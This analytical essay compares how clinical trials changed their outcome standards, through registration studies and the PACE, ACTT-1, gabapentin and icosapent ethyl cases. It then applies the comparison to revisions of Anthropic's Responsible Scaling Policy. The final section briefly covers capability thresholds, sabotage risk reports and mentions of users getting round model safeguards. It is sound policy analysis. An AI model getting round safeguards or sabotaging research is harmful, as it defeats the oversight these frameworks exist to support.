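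Several rival explanations for the drop in successful trials fit the data poorly. The later trials did not face tougher comparisons, since 64% of them used a placebo, against 60% of the earlier ones. Industry had not withdrawn either, as companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials. Successes fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21 even among trials that counted events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes, so a change in the kind of outcome explains little of the drop. More than half of the earlier trials, but only four of the later ones, used indirect measures such as blood pressure or the width of an artery.

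Kaplan and Irvin could not rule out two other explanations. Routine heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to improve outcomes, and the institute had become directly involved in running nearly 80% of its large trials. They do not claim that registration caused the fall.

The dates give a further reason to doubt that registration caused the drop in the success rate. ClinicalTrials.gov had no field for outcomes until late 2004, and 13 of the 25 later trials had appeared by the end of that year. Only one of those 13 found a benefit, so the success rate had fallen sharply before the field existed. Also, 18 of the 25 trials had started before the registry opened to the public in 2000, so their investigators registered them partway through. Stricter protocols under the institute's supervision may have contributed more to the drop than the registry did. That would still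 support pre-specification, but not registration in particular.

The earlier success rate may also have been unusually high. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found a statistically significant benefit of treatment on the primary outcome in only 33 of 120 very large trials.

### Registered and unregistered trials of similar treatments

A fairer comparison is between trials of similar treatments. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) made this comparison using 322 trials from 67 meta-analyses, which pool the results of trials on the same question. Trials registered late or not at all tended to report larger benefits than those registered in advance, with a ratio of odds ratios of 0.81. For example, if 20% of untreated patients die and trials registered in advance find no benefit from a drug, the other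 trials of that drug would typically report that about 17% of treated patients died.

The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.02, which just includes 1 (no difference). Trial size could also explain the result, because the unregistered trials were much smaller (a median of 87 participants, against 242 for those registered in advance), and small trials often report larger effects for reasons unrelated to registration.

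Other comparisons of this kind are also inconclusive. *Trial registration of abstracts from the American Society of Anesthesiologists Meetings 2010–2016* found that, among 1,070 trials presented at anaesthesia conferences, 67% of those registered in advance had positive results, compared with 73% of the rest. Chance could explain that gap. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy*, a review of exercise after knee replacement, found smaller effects in trials registered in advance. Dechartres and colleagues note that an earlier study of new cancer drugs found no difference in conclusions.

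Researchers' conduct may have improved as registration became routine. Holst and colleagues found that German trials registered more recently were less likely to have had their primary outcome changed in the registry. But they studied only trials completed by 2017, so the most recently registered ones must have been short, which left less time for changes.

### PRE-REPORT

Journals could also send reviewers the outcomes listed in a trial's registry entry. According to a survey cited in *Discrepancy review*, only about a third of people who review trial papers look at the entry, so this could help if reviewers miss switched outcomes because they never see the original ones.

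*Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End-Points of Randomised Trials (the PRE-REPORT study)* (Jones, Adams and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea at 13 medical journals. Reviewers received a data sheet that showed whether and when the trial was registered, when enrolment began, and what primary outcome was registered at that point. The journal's editors could see the sheet too. Nobody told the reviewers they were part of a study.

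PRE-REPORT used a stepped-wedge design, in which every journal starts with its usual practice and switches to the new one at a randomly chosen time. With three journals instead of 13, the year might look like this:

| Journal | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Usual review | Data sheet | Data sheet | Data sheet |
| B | Usual review | Usual review | Data sheet | Data sheet |
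| C | Usual review | Usual review | Usual review | Data sheet |

Researchers can compare each journal's papers before and after it adopts the sheet, and with papers at journals that have not yet adopted it. If authors everywhere became more careful during the year, papers at the journals without the sheet would improve too, so researchers would not mistake the trend for an effect of the sheet.

The journals received 419 eligible manuscripts and published 173 of them. Two assessors, who did not know which papers had come with a data sheet, checked whether each published primary outcome matched one that the investigators had clearly defined and registered before enrolment. The outcomes matched in 40 of 105 papers (38%) under usual review and in 27 of 68 (40%) with the sheet. In the statistical model, the sheet lowered the match rate by an estimated 6 percentage points, with a 90% confidence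 interval from a 27-point decrease to a 15-point increase. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

The measure of success was also hard for reviewers to influence. In a conference abstract on the trial, Jones and colleagues report that 49 of the 173 published trials were registered late and 7 were not registered. Those 56 papers (32%) counted as failures whatever the reviewers wrote, because a finished trial can no longer be registered in advance. Reviewers could have improved the rate by recommending rejection, but the journals published 36% of the late-registered trials they received, not significantly fewer than the 47% of those registered on time. The assessors also checked whether outcomes matched, not whether changes were disclosed. If a reviewer with the sheet had persuaded authors to declare and explain a changed outcome, as CONSORT asks, the paper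 would apparently still have counted as inconsistent.

### Giving one person the job

PRE-REPORT left reviewers to decide what to do with the information. A discrepancy review instead adds a reviewer who only compares the manuscript with its registration and lists the differences for the authors to correct or disclose. The researchers who devised the method invited 18 journals to try it. Five agreed, and two of those sent a total of 21 manuscripts.

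The original checklist covered 18 features of each study and took a median of 105 minutes per clinical trial. A shorter version with eight questions took 28 minutes. Twelve of the manuscripts were published, and their authors had fully addressed 31 of the reviewers' 59 comments and partly addressed another 10. Three manuscripts accounted for most of the ignored comments.

The pilot shows that discrepancy review is practical and that many authors cooperate. It doesn't show that the review reduces outcome switching, because there was no control group and only two of the twelve published papers were main reports of clinical trials. Neither of those two had an undisclosed change to its primary outcome, but both had undisclosed changes to secondary outcomes. The researchers propose a randomised trial, and they guess that discrepancy review could cut the share of papers with a primary-outcome discrepancy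 from 33% to 10%. The trial would need about 49 papers per group to detect a fall that large.

There is better evidence that a dedicated checker will notice switched outcomes. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, recruited 119 junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial, trained them online, and gave each one a manuscript and a checking tool. The juniors caught 61% of the switched primary outcomes that experts had identified, whereas the journals' usual reviewers had pointed out 11%. The juniors also wrongly flagged 23% of the papers without a switch, compared with 2% for the usual reviewers. In 100 papers of which 33 had a switched outcome, the juniors would catch about 20 and wrongly flag 15, while the usual reviewers would catch about 4 and wrongly flag 1. An editor would have to check the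 juniors' 35 or so flagged papers, but that takes much less work than checking all 100.

Software can now do some of this checking. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* used language models to compare registered outcomes with the results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov. The method caught 97% of outcome changes, 95% of its flags were correct, and it cost between $0.13 and $1.80 per trial. Journal papers are harder to check because they have no standard field for outcomes. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether small open models could tell if pairs of outcome descriptions matched. The best F1 score, which falls with both misses and false alarms, was 0.78 out of 1. Neither study tested whether authors would behave differently if they expected a check.

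Helping authors at the writing stage has worked less well. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, ran a randomised trial of writing templates built from reporting guidelines. The trial found no reliable evidence that authors who received a template reported their studies more completely than authors who were only told which guideline to use.

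### Why trialists left outcomes out

Whether a remedy can work depends partly on why researchers depart from their plans. A reminder may be enough for researchers who don't know the rule, but those hiding a bad result will probably ignore it. In *Frequency and reasons for outcome reporting bias in clinical trials*, Smyth, Kirkham and colleagues describe telephone interviews with 59 trialists. The interviewer had the protocol and the paper at hand and asked about each missing outcome.

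In 16 of the 59 trials, the researchers analysed a planned outcome but left it out of the paper. Smyth and colleagues judged that this had biased the published record in 15 of them, usually because the missing result was not significant. One trialist said "there are only so many negative results you can put into a paper". In 17 trials, including three of those 16, the researchers collected data they never analysed. Most of the reasons were mundane, such as missing data, funding cuts or a laboratory abroad with no electricity. But in four of the 17, the researchers lost interest in the remaining outcomes after seeing the main result.

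Smyth and colleagues found only one case of deliberate concealment. A trialist said the team had "buried" its finding that the treatment significantly increased a harm, because it worried about how service providers would react.

Smyth and colleagues describe the other omissions as unintentional, although many of these trialists knew that they were leaving out a result and that it was unfavourable or dull. They apparently did not realise that this could mislead anyone. A data sheet listing the registered outcome would tell them little they did not already know, but a reviewer who explained why the omission mattered might change their minds.

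The sample probably makes researchers look more innocent than they are. Only 22% of the invited trialists took part, and the rate was lower for industry-funded trials (18%) than for non-commercial ones (31%). Another thirteen agreed to an interview but could not take part because their industry funders would not let them share the protocol. Trialists with something to hide had good reason to decline, and those who accepted could present their motives favourably. The trials also date from 2002 to 2008, when registration was new, though Goldacre and colleagues still found gaps in knowledge about a decade later among the investigators who answered their letters.

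### How much weight each kind of evidence deserves

Kaplan and Irvin's result suggests that transparency rules had a large effect, whereas PRE-REPORT found no benefit. PRE-REPORT is stronger evidence about cause because it was randomised. Its journals switched in random order within a single year, so better heart care or a change in a funder's habits could not have produced or hidden an effect. Kaplan and Irvin compared trials published decades apart, and much else had changed in that time.

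But PRE-REPORT tested only a data sheet, at journals whose authors already knew about registration, so it does not show what would happen if registries disappeared. The comparison by Dechartres and colleagues is better evidence on that question than the heart trials, because the trials it compares tested similar treatments. It suggests that trials registered in advance report somewhat smaller benefits, though confounding or chance could explain the whole difference.

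There is good evidence that dedicated checking detects outcome switches, but little evidence that it changes what researchers do. Trained juniors and software find many switches that ordinary reviewers miss, and most authors in the small pilot responded to specific comments. Sending reviewers information without asking them to act on it is hard to recommend after a fair test. The evidence for registration is weaker than its reputation suggests, but registration is worth having even if it changes nobody's behaviour by itself, because all these checks need a dated public plan to compare the paper with.

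Penalties could plausibly reduce outcome switching, but none of these studies tested whether fines or a journal's refusal to publish do so. COMPare's letters, sent after publication, led to only one formal correction of a paper's outcomes. Penalties might still deter teams that knowingly omit results, like the one that left out its finding of harm.

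## Four cases in which a trial's standard was changed

Audits count changed outcomes, but they seldom establish who made a change, what they knew, or whether it affected how well the treatment appeared to work. In a few cases, surviving documents show some of this. Academic investigators changed the standard in PACE, a trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, and blinded statisticians proposed the change in ACTT-1, a COVID-19 trial. A drug company made the changes in its trials of gabapentin, and the regulator changed its mind about icosapent ethyl, a heart drug.

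### PACE and the definition of recovery

Chronic fatigue syndrome is a disabling illness of unknown cause. The PACE trial randomly assigned 641 British patients to four groups. One group received only specialist medical care. The other three received that care plus cognitive behavioural therapy (which challenged unhelpful beliefs about symptoms), graded exercise (a gradual increase in activity) or adaptive pacing (living within the limits of the illness). The main paper, published in February 2011, reported that behavioural therapy and graded exercise moderately improved fatigue and physical function.

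In a follow-up paper, *Recovery from chronic fatigue syndrome after treatments given in the PACE trial*, White, Goldsmith and colleagues (2013) reported that 22% of patients in each of those two groups had recovered, compared with 7% of those who had specialist care alone. Their definition of recovery was easier to meet than the one in *Protocol for the PACE trial*, which the investigators had published in 2007.

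| | 2007 protocol | 2013 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Physical function (0 to 100, higher is better) | 85 or more | 60 or more |
| Fatigue | At most 3 of 11 symptoms worse than usual | At most 18 out of 33 on a finer scoring of the same questions |
| Overall health | "Very much better" | "Much better" or "very much better" |
| Diagnosis | Meets none of three definitions of the illness | Does not meet the definition used for entry to the trial |
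| Recovered with behavioural therapy | 7% | 22% |
| Recovered with graded exercise | 4% | 22% |
| Recovered with specialist care alone | 3% | 7% |

Patients rated their physical function by answering ten questions about activities such as walking 100 metres, and had to score 65 or less to enter the trial. A patient could join with a score of 65, decline to 60, and still meet the new physical-function criterion for recovery. The fatigue criterion also overlapped with the entry rules. A patient could meet it with a total of 18 while rating seven symptoms as worse than usual, and six such ratings were enough to join. About 13% of patients were already within the new normal range on one of the two scales when they entered, according to *PACE Trial*, the investigators' website at Queen Mary University of London. The other recovery criteria limited the effect of this overlap, since patients also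 had to feel much better overall and no longer fit the diagnosis.

This case is the closest of the four to a developer changing a capability threshold, because the patients and their answers stayed the same and only the cutoff for success changed.

White and colleagues gave a reason for each change. They wrote that they lowered the cut-off for physical function because about half the working-age population would fall short of 85. A survey of English adults had found an average of 84 and a standard deviation of 24, so they treated scores of 60 (one standard deviation below the average) or higher as normal. For fatigue, they cited a new population study much larger than the one behind the original cut-off.

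The fatigue argument is the better of the two, because it depends on evidence that appeared after the protocol. The protocol had already put the average physical-function score for UK adults at about 85, so the investigators knew many ordinary people would miss that cut-off when they chose it. Subtracting a standard deviation from the average is also a poor way to define normal on this scale, because most healthy people score near the top and a minority with serious disabilities lower the average. *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome* (Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues, 2018) gives a median of 100 for adults up to the age of 60 without a significant medical condition. It also notes that patients with one class of heart failure average 57, just below the new recovery threshold.

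Nobody outside the team knows exactly when the definition changed. The investigators say they changed it before the analysis. Wilshire and colleagues date the change to more than a year after the trial ended. They found no earlier document that mentions it and no published evidence that the trial's steering committee approved it. If the investigators settled on the new definition after February 2011, they already knew that patients in the two favoured groups had better average scores on both scales. They would have had a good idea which groups would benefit from lower cut-offs, even if nobody had yet counted the recoveries.

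The 2013 paper declared changes to three thresholds and gave reasons, so an audit of undeclared changes would probably have passed it on those points. But it did not report how many patients had recovered under the original definition, and that figure came out only after a legal dispute. Retraction Watch's *UK tribunal orders release of data from controversial chronic fatigue syndrome study* (2016) recounts that Alem Matthees asked Queen Mary for anonymised patient data in March 2014. The university refused, arguing among other things that someone might identify the patients and that disclosure would damage trust in future studies. A tribunal rejected the university's appeal in August 2016.

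Matthees and six co-authors, including Wilshire and Kindlon, then applied the 2007 definition to the data. They found the recovery rates of 7%, 4% and 3% shown in the table, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Their data set lacked two of the three diagnostic definitions, but they calculated that applying those two could have lowered the number of recovered patients by at most three in each of the two therapy groups.

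Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019) defended the later definition in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, arguing that the original thresholds were so high that hardly anyone could meet them, which made a significant difference between groups almost impossible. This is a fair statistical point, because with about 160 patients per group, 7% and 3% are roughly 11 people and 5, too few to rule out a real benefit. They added that recovery was still about twice as common with the two therapies, but this is true only of behavioural therapy (7% against 3%), not exercise (4% against 3%).

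Sharpe and colleagues also preferred the new definition because it gave recovery rates closer to those in earlier studies and in their own clinical experience. This argument is much weaker, because researchers can use it only once they know the rates each definition produces. Wilshire and Kindlon (2019), in *Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder fail to restore confidence in the PACE trial*, replied that a trial must be able to contradict what its investigators expect. They described a protocol as a contract that researchers should break only in extremely unusual circumstances, and accused the investigators of treating theirs as a preliminary plan.

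### The change to PACE's primary outcome

The PACE investigators also changed their main analysis, and this change is easier to defend. The protocol would have counted the patients who improved by a set amount on both fatigue and physical function. The investigators instead compared the groups' average scores on each scale. According to *A randomised trial of adaptive pacing therapy, cognitive behaviour therapy, graded exercise* (Walwyn, Potts and colleagues), the steering committee approved the new analysis plan in May 2010, a few months after the last follow-up visit. White, Chalder and Sharpe (2015) say in *The planning, implementation and publication of a complex intervention trial* that the combined measure would have been hard to interpret, and that two independent committees approved the change before anyone examined the outcome data. The trial's statisticians did not know which treatment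 each group had received, although patients, therapists and other research staff did.

Wilshire and colleagues found that, on the original measure, 20% of patients improved with behavioural therapy and 21% with exercise, against 10% with specialist care alone. The p-values for the two comparisons were 0.015 and 0.010. Wilshire and colleagues corrected for all six comparisons in the protocol, which lowered the significance threshold to 0.008, so neither result was significant. Sharpe and colleagues thought correcting for two comparisons was enough, which would set the threshold at 0.025 and make both results significant.

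The protocol did not specify a correction, so reasonable people could disagree about whether to apply one. There is therefore still evidence of some improvement under the original plan, though it is weaker, but the claim that a fifth of patients recovered depends on the new definition. Critics also object that patients rated their own health while knowing which treatment they were getting, a problem that affects the results under either set of measures.

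In 2019 the Health Research Authority reviewed the trial at the prompting of a member of Parliament. The Authority's chair had seen no evidence that the investigators changed outcome measures to obtain a particular result, and thought they had reported the changes openly (Hawkes, *PACE chronic fatigue trial was properly conducted, says UK research watchdog*, 2019). But the Authority also said that a regulator should not interfere in scientific debates about what published results mean (*The PACE trial*, 2019). The review therefore supports the investigators' good faith but does not settle whether 60 was a sensible cut-off.

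Two years later, the body that writes clinical guidelines for the National Health Service stopped recommending graded exercise for the illness. The investigators objected that this decision ignored substantial evidence, including PACE, and Queen Mary University of London still publishes their objection.

### ACTT-1 and the length of COVID-19

ACTT-1 compared remdesivir, an antiviral drug, with a placebo in 1,062 adults in hospital with COVID-19. It started recruiting in February 2020, when doctors knew little about the course of the disease. The primary outcome was each patient's condition on day 15, measured on a scale from being at home without limitations to death.

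*Efficacy and harms of remdesivir for the treatment of COVID-19*, a review of remdesivir trials, traces the changes that followed. On March 20 the registry entry changed from a seven-point version of the scale to an eight-point one. Two days later, statisticians who did not know which patients were receiving the drug recommended changing the primary outcome to the time a patient took to recover within 28 days. Patients counted as recovered when they were well enough to leave hospital, or were staying there only to avoid infecting others. The team adopted the change in early April. According to Yarahmadi and colleagues, the stated reason was that data from outside the trial suggested COVID-19 could last longer than doctors had first thought.

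Suppose patients typically recover after 23 days on placebo and 18 on the drug. Most people in both groups would still be ill on day 15, so a single check that day might miss the benefit. Measuring time to recovery would detect it.

The change is credible because the trial was double-blind and the statisticians who proposed the new outcome could not see how the groups compared. The registry's dated versions also let outsiders confirm that the original outcome was different. Someone who knew only the dates might still be suspicious, because officials announced a positive result about five weeks after the proposal.

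The final results give further reason for confidence in the switch. The median time to recovery was 10 days with remdesivir and 15 with placebo. *Remdesivir in COVID-19* also reports that patients on the drug had 1.5 times the odds of improvement on the clinical scale on which the original outcome was based. Because the drug looked beneficial on both measures, the switch did not turn a failure into a success.

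Neither measure established that remdesivir saved lives. *Therapeutic Effectiveness and Safety of Repurposing Drugs for the Treatment of COVID-19* gives a hazard ratio for death of 0.73 in ACTT-1, meaning a 27% lower death rate among patients on the drug. But the confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 1.03, so the result was also consistent with no effect. Solidarity, a larger trial, found a ratio of 0.95, with an interval from 0.81 to 1.11. The switch did not cause this uncertainty, because death alone was not ACTT-1's primary outcome before or after it. *FDA efficiency for approval process of COVID-19 therapeutics* describes how early results from ACTT-1 helped remdesivir obtain emergency authorisation in the United States.

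### Gabapentin and the company's own files

Pfizer and Parke-Davis, a company it had taken over, sponsored trials of the drug gabapentin for migraine, bipolar disorder and two kinds of pain, none of which the FDA had approved it to treat. Doctors may prescribe a drug for unapproved uses, but without an FDA review of the evidence they depend heavily on published papers.

Health insurers and consumers later sued Pfizer, which had to hand over internal documents. A researcher serving as an expert for the plaintiffs' lawyers received the protocols and internal research reports. In 2009 she and her colleagues, led by Swaroop Vedula, published a comparison of these documents with the journal articles. They had files on 20 trials, 12 of them published, and found that the company had changed primary outcomes between protocol and paper. *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070*, a review of how researchers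 use such files, quotes their conclusion that selective reporting "threatens the validity of evidence for the effectiveness of off-label interventions".

An outside audit of the kind described earlier would have missed most of this. Eight of the 20 trials were unpublished, so an auditor who started from journal articles would not have known to look for them. To check the other 12, the auditor would have needed a public record of the original outcomes, but many of the papers date from before 2005, when few trials had a registry entry that listed outcomes. Without such a record, a paper that presented a new primary outcome as the planned one would have looked normal.

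The company's research reports showed what it had done in its trials, which even a perfect registry would not. *Differences in Reporting of Analyses in Internal Company Documents*, a later study of the same litigation files, compared what the company planned, what it did and what it published. If a protocol names a pain score as the primary outcome and the paper does not mention it, an auditor with only those two documents cannot tell whether the staff failed to collect the scores or analysed them and disliked the result, but the internal report can show which happened.

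Some of the files are also relevant to motive. *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases* drew on marketing assessments the company had prepared or commissioned, and on documents from an earlier whistleblower case. A registry would never contain such material. But internal files do not always show when a decision was made or who had seen which results at the time.

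The source of the documents is a reason for some caution. Vedula's team included a paid expert for one side in the lawsuit, and *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* lists litigation consulting fees as a competing interest. The files covered only the trials that the company disclosed during the case. But the central finding comes from comparing the company's protocols with its papers, which leaves less room for bias than judging its motives would.

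It is hard to say how much the changes altered medical practice, but a different drug, the antidepressant reboxetine, gives an idea of the possible scale. When other researchers obtained unpublished material on it, they found that the published data had overestimated its benefit over placebo by up to 115%, according to *European Medicines Agency Policy 0070*. That figure includes the effect of leaving whole trials unpublished, so switched outcomes account for at most part of it.

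### Icosapent ethyl and a regulator's change of mind

Icosapent ethyl is a purified omega-3 fatty acid that lowers blood triglycerides. FDA approved it in 2012 for people with severely raised levels. Its maker, Amarin, also wanted to sell it to a much larger group, people with moderately raised triglycerides who were taking statins and had a high risk of heart disease.

Amarin tested the drug on such patients in the ANCHOR trial. According to *Lipid Effects of Icosapent Ethyl in Women with Diabetes Mellitus*, ANCHOR ran from December 2009 to February 2011 and treated each patient for 12 weeks. Twelve weeks is long enough to measure a change in blood fats but far too short to count heart attacks, so the trial relied on a surrogate outcome, a quick measurement that researchers expect to predict what patients care about. FDA had agreed to the use of this surrogate in advance in a Special Protocol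 Assessment.

In 2013 FDA withdrew the agreement because trials of other drugs had cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides in patients on statins prevented heart attacks and strokes. ANCHOR had ended about two years earlier, and its results were already in print, for example in *Effects of icosapent ethyl on lipid and inflammatory parameters* (Brinton, Ballantyne and colleagues, 2013). FDA therefore knew the trial's results when it changed the standard, but its reason came from other trials and would have applied whatever ANCHOR had found. Amarin knew about the change and the reason for it, but it had relied on the agreement when it designed and paid for a trial.

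A much larger trial, REDUCE-IT, was already under way. It followed 8,179 patients for a median of 4.9 years and counted cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks, strokes, procedures to reopen arteries and unstable angina (chest pain that may precede a heart attack). *The Road to Approval* reports that 17.2% of patients on icosapent ethyl had at least one of these events, compared with 22.0% on placebo. About 21 people would have to take the drug for five years for one of them to avoid an event. In 2019, FDA approved the drug for reducing cardiovascular risk, according to *Effect of statin add-on therapy on cardiovascular mortality*.

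This result suggests that FDA's decision had a real cost. If the drug works as well as REDUCE-IT indicates, some patients who could have started taking it years earlier had heart attacks or strokes that it would have prevented. (Doctors could still prescribe it to them, but Amarin lacked FDA approval for that use.)

But REDUCE-IT does not show that FDA was wrong about the surrogate. *The role of structured inpatient lipid protocols* notes that the benefit does not appear to depend on how far triglycerides fell. If so, ANCHOR measured something that had little to do with why the drug helps, and approving the drug on that basis would have been right only by luck. A regulator that accepted the same evidence for other drugs would have approved some that had no cardiovascular benefit.

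Researchers also disagree about the size of the benefit, and *Cardiovascular Diseases and Marine Oils* notes that REDUCE-IT has been controversial since its publication. The trial used mineral oil as its placebo. *Cardiovascular, electrophysiologic, and hematologic effects of omega-3 fatty acids beyond reducing hypertriglyceridemia* reports that levels of LDL cholesterol, which contributes to heart disease, rose by 10.2% in the placebo group and 3.1% in the treated group. If the oil caused the larger rise, part of the apparent benefit could come from harm to the placebo group. But LDL levels started low, at about 75 mg/dL, so the groups ended up only about 5 mg/dL apart, which is probably too little to explain the whole result. The evidence is also weaker for people without existing heart disease. *Identification and management of patients at high-risk for cardiovascular disease* gives event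 rates of 12.2% and 13.6% for them, a difference that chance could explain.

### What separates a defensible change from an indefensible one

| Case | What the people making the change could know | Where the reason came from | Result under the old standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE, recovery | Possibly the main results by group | Population surveys, and later the recovery rates themselves | Missing from the paper; released after a legal fight |
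| ACTT-1 | Not which patients had the drug | Outside data on the length of the illness | Published |
| Gabapentin | The company held the results when it published | Unclear | Sometimes available only in company files |
| Icosapent ethyl | The trial's full results | Trials of other drugs | Published |

Neither the timing of a change nor its disclosure is enough to show whether the change was good. FDA acted latest relative to the trial's results, but its decision is easier to defend than the new definition of recovery in PACE, even though the PACE investigators disclosed their new thresholds and gave reasons for them.

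A better test is whether the same people would have made the same change if the results had gone the other way. FDA very probably would have, because its doubts concerned every drug that relied on the surrogate. The ACTT-1 statisticians would have, because they did not know the results. The PACE investigators seem much less likely to have lowered the cut-off to 60 if doing so had erased the advantage of the treatments they favoured, but that is a judgement about motive, which the documents cannot prove.

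Reporting the result under both standards reduces the need for such judgements. Readers of the ACTT-1 results could see that remdesivir also did better on the clinical scale, so there was little to dispute. The PACE investigators had the data to report both sets of rates. If the 2013 paper had given the rates under the original definition (7%, 4% and 3%) next to the new ones, readers could have decided for themselves whether that definition was too strict.

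The direction of a change also matters, mainly because of who gains from it. The new standard in PACE favoured treatments that its investigators had long supported, and a company that switches to a better-looking outcome can sell more of its drug. FDA made its standard stricter and had no product to sell. But a stricter standard also needs good reasons, because it can do harm, as the delay to icosapent ethyl suggests.

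Four chosen cases cannot show how often each kind of change occurs. These four are well documented because patients campaigned, insurers sued, a pandemic drew attention or a company lost a large market. Most amendments attract no such scrutiny, and many are probably routine and sensible. Hindsight also makes ACTT-1 look better because its two measures agreed, but the decision to switch would have been just as sound if they had not.

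## How AI developers have changed their thresholds

Critics of the PACE trial could compare its dated protocol with its dated paper. Outsiders can compare versions of an AI developer's safety framework in much the same way if the company keeps the old ones public. An auditor of trials would ask when each revision took effect, what the company knew about its models by then, whether the revision loosened or tightened the requirements, what reason the company gave, and whether it published a redline, a copy marking every change from the previous version.

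Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026 and gave reasons for most of the changes. In mid-2026 its policy page had redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 2.1 or the two big rewrites, 2.0 and 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite, though, would have marked nearly every line.

### Anthropic's first rewrite

Anthropic replaced its original policy on October 15, 2024. After a year under that policy, the company had reviewed its own compliance and admitted four shortfalls:

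- It finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tasks that the policy named for testing a model's autonomy, without updating the policy.
- Some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step.
- In one area, staff had not designed the tests to show the safety margin that the policy required, a sixfold difference in scale.

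Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The new policy relaxed some of the rules the company had not met. It extended the interval between full evaluations to six months and dropped the sixfold margin, which Anthropic said the science of testing could not yet support. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the new policy as a "more flexible and nuanced approach".

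Anthropic's larger change was to give up pre-specified tests. Under version 2.0, staff instead had to argue, from the best evidence they had at the time, that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. Anthropic argued that tests fixed in advance can miss new dangers or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These points are reasonable, but a company that picks its tests after training a model has the same freedom that trial registration was meant to take away from drug sponsors.

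In the LessWrong forum discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one participant objected that the decision would rest with a chief executive who is "hugely incentivized to decide to deploy models". Another replied that the old policy had not fully specified any test either, nor had it suggested that Anthropic would design its tests before training a model. If so, Anthropic gave up less than the critic supposed. Still, a vaguer policy is harder to breach, and the old one was specific enough for Anthropic to find four departures from it.

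Version 2.0 also loosened a threshold. The 2023 policy had required stronger protections for a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help. Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had first set, did not justify those protections, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that only prompts more testing and faster preparation. It also tightened the policy by adding a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI research.

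### A narrower security standard before a launch

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on March 31, 2025, mostly added requirements. It created a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and split the AI research threshold into two levels. But it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Anthropic instead promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

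Version 2.2 followed on May 14 and changed one footnote about the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against theft of the files that make up a trained model. The only attackers the standard had explicitly excluded from its scope were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3 protections.

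No capability threshold moved, but the protections required at that threshold became easier to provide. Anthropic argued that the biological and chemical risks at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to those risks. This may well be right, but it does not depend on any new evidence, so the company could have made the same argument when it rewrote the standard in October 2024. Perhaps nobody examined the footnote closely until staff had to comply with it, or perhaps staff found that they could not comply in time. The redline and changelog are equally consistent with both explanations.

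### The end of the unconditional pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026. It ended the promise to pause whenever protections were not ready, which mattered more than any change to the thresholds. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections.

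The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Of the recommendations, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a later version with the same structure, states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A promise to delay survives in two situations, both of which concern models that cross the AI research threshold:

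- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

If a less careful rival is close behind, Anthropic has promised no delay, although it says it would strongly consider one.

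Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the total risk depends on every developer. It said that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This argument is strong if rivals would take that company's place, but much weaker if a pause by a leading company would push rivals or governments to act. Competition was not new in 2026, and Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It therefore changed its promise because of a forecast, before it had to choose whether to pause. Anthropic (2026) also said that more than two years with the policy had taught it a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings.

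There is some public evidence of what Anthropic knew when it made this revision. On February 10, two weeks earlier, it had determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold called AI R&D-4, but wrote that confidently ruling out that it had was "becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* later concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very low risk of this kind.

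Anthropic weakened its promise when its models were close to one of its thresholds. The timing doesn't show that the approaching threshold caused the change, since a rewrite of this size probably takes months. The new policy also added requirements for Anthropic to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a roadmap of safety goals, though Anthropic describes the goals as "not hard commitments".

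### Two changes to the AI research threshold

In version 3.0, Anthropic described the threshold for AI research partly as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, from April 2, 2026, Anthropic chose the rate of progress.

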